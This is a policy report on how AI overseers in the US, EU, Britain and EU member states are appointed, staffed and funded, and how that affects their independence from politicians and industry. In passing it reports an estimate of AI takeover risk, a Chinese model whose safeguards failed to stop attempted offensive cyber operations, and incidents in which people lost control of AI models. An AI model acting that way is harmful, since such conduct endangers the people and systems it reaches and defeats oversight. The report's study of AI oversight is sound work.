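# How AI regulators are appointed and staffed, and what this does to their independence

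## Who chooses regulators, and what makes them independent?

A regulator is a public body that can make or enforce binding rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides which medicines companies may sell, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes action against companies that deceive customers or block competition. Artificial intelligence (AI) has few regulators of its own so far. Many of the offices governments have set up for it study and test AI models, and some of these cannot order a company to do anything. The term "AI overseer" covers any public body that tests, supervises or regulates AI, with or without the power to issue binding orders.

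The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre is an overseer, not a regulator. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since 2026. A regulator can usually compel companies to hand over documents, whereas a testing centre without that power sees only what they agree to show it.

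### Independence from politicians and independence from industry

An independent regulator decides on the evidence, without direction from politicians or the companies it oversees. A regulator can be independent of one and not the other. Metzger (2011) writes in *Designing Agency Independence* that the way to build an independent agency depends on what it should be independent from. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) lists the industry, the government, politicians, consumers and other interest groups as having reasons to pressure a regulator.

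To shield a regulator from politicians, legislators give its members fixed terms, allow their dismissal only for stated faults such as neglect of duty ("for-cause protection"), or let the body raise its own money. Shielding it from industry takes different rules, such as banning officials from owning shares in regulated companies, or imposing a cooling-off period after they leave office, during which they may not take certain jobs or lobby their old agency.

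Most regulators in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, have independent status. The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022) puts the share at 87 percent in energy, 84 percent in electronic communications and only about 50 percent in air transport. These figures describe legal status, and the OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) argues that institutional design alone does not make a regulator independent.

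Funding a regulator through fees on the companies it regulates strengthens its independence from politicians but weakens its independence from industry. A regulator funded by a yearly grant from the legislature can lose its budget after an unpopular decision. Fees remove that threat, and the OECD found that roughly half of fee-funded regulators set the level of the fees themselves. But such a regulator needs the companies to keep paying. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks, could lose a bank's fees if the bank switched to another supervisor by changing its legal form. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls the office perhaps the worst offender among the banking agencies, because it seems to have courted fee-paying "customers" with the promise of lax supervision. It let one bank, IndyMac,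 backdate an injection of capital so that the bank's books looked stronger. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010.

### Four ways to fill a post

Only the president can nominate people to the top posts at most US regulators, and nominees need the Senate's consent. The Senate can block them by voting no or by never holding a vote. Some regulators, such as the FDA, have a single head, but many are commissions. *Dismantling Independence*, a study by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works to improve the federal government, counts 33 full-time boards and commissions, not all of them regulators. Of these, 23 have a partisan-balance rule, which caps the number of members from one party. The Senate long considered nominees in pairs, one from each party, and about 90 percent of Federal Election Commission members up to 2020 joined that way.

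The president decides whether to dismiss a Senate-confirmed official. The heads of the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have never had protection against dismissal. Members of 17 of the 33 boards could be dismissed only for cause until 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner at will. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, interprets the ruling as applying to every federal regulator except the governors of the Federal Reserve.

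MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, dislikes the decision but thinks it changes little, because presidents already steered commissions by choosing which member would be chair. The Federal Communications Commission dropped its rule on balanced news coverage under Ronald Reagan, imposed net neutrality (a duty on internet providers to treat all traffic alike) under Barack Obama, and repealed it under Donald Trump. MacCarthy sees these swings as part of democracy, since voters chose the presidents who wanted them. This is a real argument against making regulators completely independent of politicians, but it doesn't justify industry influence, since nobody elects companies. The usual argument for letting companies near a regulator is that they know things it needs to know.

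In parliamentary systems, a minister usually makes the appointment. A British minister picks the chair of a regulator such as Ofcom, which oversees broadcasting and online safety, after an open competition. A committee of MPs may question the candidate and publish an unfavourable report, but in most cases the minister can go ahead anyway. The minister can also dismiss the chair on grounds set out in the law governing the regulator. American department heads fill many posts in a similar way, often without any involvement from the legislature. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the first director of what is now CAISI in February 2024 without a Senate vote, and a later secretary can usually replace such a director.

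Below the top level, most of the people who inspect, test and draft rules are civil servants, whom managers hire on merit in open competition. Politicians cannot veto individual hires, though a government can freeze hiring or cut the budget. Managers can dismiss civil servants for poor work or misconduct, or when they abolish the post, and an established employee can appeal. In the United States the appeal goes to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose own members hold Senate-confirmed posts. According to the Partnership for Public Service, President Trump's dismissals left the board without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act, for several months, so it could not decide cases. A junior tester's job security therefore depends indirectly on how the president treats the board. New recruits have weaker rights while they are on probation, which matters at offices as young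 as the AI testing centres.

Governments also appoint outside experts to panels that take up a few days of their year. The FDA, for example, chooses outside scientists for its advisory committees. They keep their university or hospital jobs, declare their financial interests and vote on questions about particular drugs, and the agency may reject their advice. Outsiders seldom have a veto over who sits on such a panel, and the official who appoints it can often dismiss it. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the federal government's vaccine advisory committee. Panels can attract AI researchers who would never take a civil-service salary, but their main income still comes from elsewhere, which in AI may well mean a company.

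### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known statement of the idea in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves and that it is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

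Stigler's argument starts from the state's legal power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. It will often prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because subsidies would attract new companies to share them. Each voter bears too little of the cost to study the issue, while the companies have good reason to organise and to supply a political party with votes and money. In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so trucks competed less with railways) and where roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter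 for six-wheel trucks.

Stigler argued that criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission, the old railway regulator, for favouring the railways made about as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He thought a different commission would need different political support, and commissioners whose rewards did not depend on their services to the industry. Preaching to the commissioners, or to the people who appointed them, would in his view achieve nothing. If he is right, choosing better people would not help much on its own. But rewards include pay and later careers, so even on his account some staffing rules could make a difference.

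Accusations of regulatory capture multiplied after 1971, but the evidence did not keep up. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives an example that was popular in the older literature. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision was almost entirely nominal and that it would come to take the railways' view as it grew older. The letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to be captured, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that it was.

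Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

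By Carpenter and Moss's standard, neither a motive nor the fact that companies benefited is enough to prove regulatory capture. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book in The New Rambler, notes that they admit probably no case meets this very high standard without controversy. They accept that they may miss some real capture, but they think false alarms are far more common.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation, or to replace both it and the agency. They also add "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules or enforcement weakened, whereas Stigler mostly worried about rules that kept out competitors. They suggest that corrosive capture inside an agency often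 follows when the agency becomes more independent of the legislature, a trade-off similar to that of the thrift regulator's fees.

A historian needs evidence of this standard to conclude that an agency was captured, but legislators writing appointment rules for a new regulator can reasonably act on less. They are trying to lower a risk, and by the time anyone could prove capture, the harm would be done.

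### Money, information and shared outlook

Companies can influence a regulator in several ways, and rules that stop one may not stop another. The most familiar is money. This can mean bribes, but more often the agency depends on the companies for its funds, legislators whom the companies support put pressure on it, or its officials hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. The last of these is the main worry about the revolving door, the movement of people in either direction between a regulator and the industry it regulates. There is a large literature in finance on how much the revolving door changes regulators' decisions.

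Companies can use information to influence even an official who wants nothing from the industry. US agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that companies can exploit this by overwhelming officials with technical material. She calls the result "information capture". An agency may also depend on companies for facts it cannot check.

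Kwak focuses on "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook. He argues that regulators more readily accept the views of people they see as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's regular supervisor, answered, "No, I'm one of you." By contrast, people who apply to work at the EPA tend to have strong views on protecting the environment, and scholars often cite it as an agency that industry has not captured.

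The evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from laboratories. Volunteers sorted into arbitrary groups give more money to members of their own group and trust them more. Nobody can run that experiment on bank regulators, and Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that culture decided an outcome. Officials at the banking agencies could also give respectable reasons for deregulation at the time. Still, supervisors probably share habits of mind that show up in nearly everyone else. Gift bans and cooling-off periods do little about these habits, and the choice of whom to hire probably does more.

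### Why staffing matters so much for AI

This matters especially for AI because so few people can judge a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of the day). Doing it well takes experience of training such models or trying to break them. A handful of companies own most of the computing power needed for that work and employ most of the people with the experience. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that officials who know their own ignorance go for advice to those who have the knowledge, and that the dominant technology companies supplying it are anything but disinterested.

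Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about industry influence in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* None of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and information management, such as OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, in nine. One expert compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, because the field had few credible leaders who worked outside industry and were unlikely to want a job there later. A former congressional staffer thought that more technical staff in Congress sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. These staff may bring industry's outlook with them, or they may spot unworkable proposals, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

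Most of those interviewed did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at that point, and they mainly feared weak rules or none. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, goes further and counts 249 instances of capture mechanisms, most commonly efforts to shape the public debate and the evasion of existing law. This is some evidence that the industry acts with intent, but it does not show that policy moved away from the public interest as a result, which Carpenter and Moss would also ask for.

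Some evidence also goes against the simplest form of the information story. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments on possible federal AI rules and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Companies do not seem to be overwhelming the agencies with citations. But the study does not cover private meetings or the test results that companies choose to share with officials.

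AI oversight in the United States is scattered. As of December 2026 the country has no single AI regulator, and the comments in the same study came from 40 proceedings at 10 federal agencies. MacCarthy would like Congress to create a bipartisan five-member commission for the digital industries, and still prefers that design even though a president could now dismiss its members at will. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because AI companies might capture it and partly because the many established interests threatened by advanced AI would also try. For now, each agency has to find its own people who understand the technology, and it recruits from the same small pool as the companies.

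## Who has run the US government's AI testing centre?

CAISSI has had three names and three directors since 2023, and one director lasted less than a week. It has had only an acting director since July 20, 2026. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement and technical standards. President Joe Biden's administration set it up without an act of Congress, and President Donald Trump's administration has been able to rename it, change its purpose and replace its head in the same way.

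### From safety institute to standards centre

The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its first director, from February 2024, was Elizabeth Kelly, a lawyer who came from the White House, where she had worked on the order as an economic adviser. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their new models before release. By the end of the year the institute and its British counterpart had published joint tests of one model from each company.

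The institute's first public row over staffing was about Paul Christiano, whom Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named head of AI safety in April 2024. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models (getting them to behave as their makers intend) and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities. A month before the announcement, the news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the appointment. They complained that the department had rushed it, feared for the institute's objectivity, and objected to Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. Many people in both groups worry a great deal about AI destroying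 humanity, and Christiano had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die.

VentureBeat relied on anonymous sources, and no mass resignation followed. Christiano was also a strong candidate, since few people had built tests of this kind. The critics seem to have worried more about his beliefs than about money, though he had until then been a trustee of the body that elects part of Anthropic's board. The department filled the post itself, so there was no public hearing where either side could make its case.

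Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. Kelly left the next month and later joined Anthropic. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre would stay within NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025).

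That is an unusual role for an overseer, and many people expected the centre to drop safety and promote AI. But it continued testing models (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026) and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Its present name dates from late summer 2026 and reflects Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

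### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns to lead the centre. Burns was a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, and journalists have given two accounts of why.

The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign. According to a summary in MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Post said the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The government was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain. Burns's public LinkedIn profile listed his time at Anthropic. If the Post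 is right, whoever vetted him either missed this or did not expect the White House to mind.

Mitchell reported in the conservative Daily Signal on April 23 that the department had selected Fall instead of Burns while Burns was still going through onboarding. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article first said that Burns would leave the centre, but the site later withdrew that line.

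The two accounts may describe the same four days, since someone four days into a government job is still onboarding. They differ over why the department reversed its choice of director, and the department gave no reason. Both rely on unnamed sources. Later coverage mostly follows the Post's account, but some of it only repeats the Post, so it adds less support than it seems to. Still, a department that changes its mind about a director within a week has usually met an objection, and no one has publicly suggested any other objection.

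Burns had recently left Anthropic and, as director, would have been testing the models of a former employer and its closest rivals. This was a reasonable objection based on independence from industry, but the administration did not make it in public. The Post's account instead suggests a problem of independence from politicians, who removed the head of a testing centre because they were quarrelling with a company.

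### Chris Fall's three months

Fall had no such history with an AI company. MeriTalk reports that Fall spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, after directing the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall had earlier held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office. Fall had long experience managing government research, but less direct experience of frontier models than Burns.

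In early May Fall announced wider testing work with AI companies. The same month the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website on the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

A month later, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) called the result in effect a licensing regime that could extend to other companies. Fall's office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people with the president's ear, including the chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and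 the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, and finds little sign that the evaluations affected it. Transformer's account relies on what insiders chose to tell reporters. Whether or not that account is right, the centre had no legal power to make anyone act on its findings.

Fall resigned on July 20. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the news first, and Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official then said that the appointment had always been temporary and that the NIST director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. This may be true, but the department's April statement called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. A House Democrat later wrote that public reporting showed the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. There is such reporting for Burns, but the news stories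 about Fall describe a resignation.

Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had taken over NIST only on June 30, also became acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks" but had not filled the post by November 8.

### The halt to published evaluations

On June 2, 2026 Trump signed an executive order that put other agencies in charge of judging AI models' most sensitive abilities. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible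 Time*. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an unsigned entry on an advocacy site, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials.

The first objection on record from Congress came from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, who wrote on June 26 to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role and warned that foreign adversaries could steal American technology or disrupt the country's technology infrastructure. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre had shown companies which Chinese models to avoid. He asked the two officials to let the centre publish as far as possible.

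Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13. Khanna (2026) asked him to explain the departures of Burns and Fall, the missing web pages and the blocked reports by September 1. Khanna also complained that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed the centre to publish such evaluations as appropriate.

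The halt was partial. In July NIST published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. All the published evaluations that Budd and Khanna cite concern Chinese models. An administration risks little by releasing bad news about a foreign competitor, and the real test is whether it will do so for an American company. In 2024 the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published results on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

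Publication matters more to this centre than it would to a regulator. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug whether or not it publishes its reasoning, but a testing centre without binding powers can only report what it finds. Customers and outside researchers cannot use those findings to put pressure on a company if only other officials may see them. There are good reasons to keep some results on cyberattacks and weapons secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, but those reasons apply much less to results on censorship in a chatbot.

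### Closer to the White House

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a page last updated on September 30, 2026, describes the centre as a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director. None of its six teams was hiring at the time.

Two weeks later Reuters, relaying a story in The Information, reported a different plan (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Under it, three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. That would be around April, the month of Burns's removal, so the White House was involved with the department's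 consent well before anyone reported it. In October Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The AP story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reported that the centre had lost staff and stopped publishing its research.

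An informal line like this depends on who is at the other end, and by late November some of those people had left. Cairncross's exit became public on November 19. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he wanted to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats take over the Senate in January. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) cites reports that Stephen Miller, now Trump's chief of staff, had pushed for the departure, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials. Miller's predecessor, Wiles, had coordinated AI policy across the government for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.

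### Which of these officials the Senate confirmed

The director of CAISSI does not need the Senate's consent. The Constitution and various statutes require Senate confirmation for certain posts, but as of July 2026 no statute set out the centre's duties. Raimondo named Kelly, and Fall started work within weeks of the department's choice. In a letter, Khanna wrote of the administration having a new director "nominated", but the department only has to announce one.

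Most of the officials above the director did go through the Senate.

| Post | Holder, by reports from October and November 2026 | Confirmed by the Senate? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce secretary | Howard Lutnick | Yes, in February 2025 |
| NIST director | Arvind Raman | Yes, took office June 30, 2026 |
| CAISSI director | Vacant, with Raman acting | Not required |
| Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Michael Kratsios | Yes, in March 2025 |
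| National cyber director | Kirsten Davies, acting | Only for another post, at the Pentagon |

NIST had no confirmed director between the start of 2025 and the end of June 2026, so when Burns lost the job, Lutnick was the nearest official up the chain whom the Senate had confirmed for his post. NIST (2026) announced Raman's confirmation on July 6, and two weeks later Raman was running CAISI too. The centre is now led by a Senate-confirmed official for the first time, but Raman also has to run the rest of NIST.

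The Senate's approval of Raman to run NIST did not amount to a review of CAISSI either. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), which followed Raman's hearing in March, the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, asked first about money that NIST was withholding from centres that help small manufacturers. This was reasonable, since NIST is a large agency and CAISSI is a very small part of it. But it means that nobody has had to explain to the Senate, as a condition of running CAISSI, how they would handle a dangerous model or pressure from the White House.

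### Interference, or influence and money

AP reports that some critics worry the new reporting line might let the White House politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials could alter or mute the centre's results to please the technology industry. On this view, the centre could lose its independence from industry as well as from politicians, because companies may find it easier to sway a president's aide than a NIST scientist. The removal of Burns, the halt to publication and the export-control decision, in which business leaders were involved, all support the critics' concerns.

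Others told AP that getting closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. This argument has merit, because an office that reports to the people who make the decisions has a better chance of being heard. In June CAISSI had little influence, even though it had tested the model at the centre of the dispute. Britain's experience offers some support. Its AI Security Institute cannot give companies orders either, but Transformer credits it with more influence across government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISSI found.

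But the British institute also has far more money, which makes it hard to say how much its political access contributes. AP gives CAISSI's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer's funding ratio is lower because it also counts a $10 million loan to CAISSI from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the American total to about $15 million a year. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

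In the summer, members of Congress proposed larger sums for the centre than the White House did. A bill that the House Science Committee considered in late June would have written the centre's role into law and raised its funding to $20 million, the most that the House's spending limits then allowed. A broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have authorised $100 million. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Its motive may be harmless, since a company may well prefer one competent federal tester to many less competent ones, but its lobbying is another reason to publish the test results.

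White House control does not seem to have been mainly a way for the centre to gain influence, since that should by now have brought it a permanent director, new staff or a report on an American model. Six months after Lutnick reportedly invited the White House in, the centre's teams were not hiring, and in November AP still put its budget at $10 million.

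## Who appoints AI overseers in Europe, Britain and the US states?

The heads of most other AI overseers, like the director of CAISI, take office without a legislative vote. The European Commission staffs the EU's AI Office itself, and British ministers chose the chair of the AI Security Institute. California voters elect the official who enforces the state's law on frontier models.

### The AI Office in Brussels

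The Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act defines the office as a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The office is one directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. Unlike CAISSI, it is a regulator. Since August 2, 2026 it has had the power to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task), examine the models, order corrections and impose fines.

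The Commission appoints the AI Office's director without an outside vote, as it does its other directors. On November 18, 2026, it announced three for other departments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU names three new directors in justice, research, and secretariat shake-up* (2026). The AI Office's first director, Lucilla Sioli, was already in charge of AI policy at DG CONNECT. The European Parliament questions each candidate for commissioner and then votes on all of them together, so its members had a say over Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, but not over the officials who work for her.

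The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any national government. This gives the Commission's AI Office some protection if, say, it investigates a company that a prime minister regards as a national champion. The office has much less protection from the Commission's leaders, who also promote the European AI industry and negotiate with Washington over trade.

The European Commission's AI Office is small for its job. Before its new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. On July 28, 2026, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* put the unit that evaluates models at 36. The difference may come from departures, or from whether the count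 includes support staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined 71 for the safety and compliance units, which do most of the enforcement.

The Commission wants more staff, partly because amendments to the Act in 2026 put the office in charge of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 more staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers about 40 posts during 2027, which the Commission may postpone or cancel if the EU's budget talks go badly. In October, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reported criticism within Europe of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

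The terms of these jobs affect independence as well as expertise. Recruits get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. A manager can remove an awkward inspector by letting the contract lapse, which is much easier than dismissing a permanent official. After six years even a good inspector has to look for other work, and the companies the office supervises are among the obvious employers. Candidates must be EU citizens with a satisfactory command of a second EU language, which excludes most researchers at the American companies and, since Brexit, most of those in London. Lawyers may qualify with experience gained at a public authority or from advising regulated companies. The call mentions conflicts of interest once, to say that rules on them will apply.

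A dispute over a different appointment has tested those rules. In 2026 four civil society groups complained of a conflict of interest in Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's choice of a special envoy for industrial AI. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), dated November 12, is the public record of the case. The envoy advises and doesn't enforce the AI Act, so the case is weak evidence about the AI Office's inspectors. But the Commission both chose the envoy and judged the envoy's interests, and the Ombudsman can only recommend that it act differently.

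### Sixty outside experts

Article 68 of the Act adds a scientific panel of independent experts to bring in knowledge the AI Office lacks. The Commission appointed 60 members on June 1, 2026 for renewable two-year terms. A majority of the panel can formally warn the office that a model may pose a risk across the EU, and the office can then investigate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a third of the members can back a request for information from a company, but the office may refuse to pass it on.

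It is easier for foreigners to join the panel than the office's staff. Only four-fifths of the panel's members must come from the EU and its close associates, and 11 of the 60 are from elsewhere, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The European Commission's list of November 5, 2026 shows Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair. The members nominate a chair, but the Commission makes the appointment.

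The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter about companies than about politics. During their term, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from being employed by an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Applicants must declare their jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years, any patents the panel's work might affect, and the relevant interests of their spouse, parents and children. They must also list current investments worth more than €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the field.

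Applicants can declare an interest and still be appointed. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) explains that officials read each form and decide whether there is a real conflict. If there is, they can reject the applicant, or appoint the person but keep them out of particular meetings, drafting work or votes. This is sensible, since a ban on everyone who had ever worked for an AI company would exclude many of the best candidates. Two members of the panel, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI.

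The declarations are public, but the Commission promises technical measures to keep them out of search engine results, so someone who searches for an expert's name may not find them.

The panel's weak point is its dependence on the Commission. It is supposed to inform the Commission's enforcement, but the Commission selects its members, judges their interests and can dismiss those who break the independence rules. Commission staff also run the panel's secretariat and assign most of its paid tasks. Politis reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has become chief scientific adviser, and he was still on the panel's list of November 5. Anyone holding both roles would be advising the office from inside and outside at once. The conditions for membership also allow former politicians, and one member, Emilija Stojmenova Duh, was Slovenia's digital minister until 2024. None of this shows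 that the panel will be timid. On October 9 it held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of AI models, a subject a timid panel might have avoided.

### National authorities, many of them missing

Each EU country enforces most of the rules for other AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Article 70*, which the European Commission reproduces with the 2026 amendments, requires each country to designate at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale, and a market surveillance authority investigates systems already in use. These authorities must act "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must give them enough money and enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Governments must also review those needs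 every year and report to the Commission on resources every two years.

Article 70 of the AI Act does not specify who should appoint the head of an authority, for how long, or on what grounds a government may dismiss that person. By contrast, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a transparent appointment by a parliament, government, head of state or independent body, a term of at least four years, and dismissal only for serious misconduct or because the person no longer meets the conditions for the job. The AI Act sets similar requirements in a few sensitive areas. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that authorities must be "fully independent" where AI is used in biometrics, policing, migration and justice. For everything else, a government department can be the authority if it acts impartially.

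Many countries have still not chosen their authorities, though the deadline was August 2, 2025. On June 17, 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, counted only nine of the 27 countries with both kinds of authority in place. Another 12 had done part of the work and six had named nobody. On August 6 B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor, so Danes had nowhere to complain under rules that already applied. The Commission can take a government to court over such delays, but that is slow.

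The countries that did choose picked very different kinds of body. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed Italy's cybersecurity agency, Latvia's consumer protection centre and Luxembourg's data protection commission as contact points, though Luxembourg's choice still awaited a final national decision. It listed Ireland's as the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. A minister cannot be independent of politicians, and this one is also responsible for attracting investment to a country where many American technology companies have their European headquarters.

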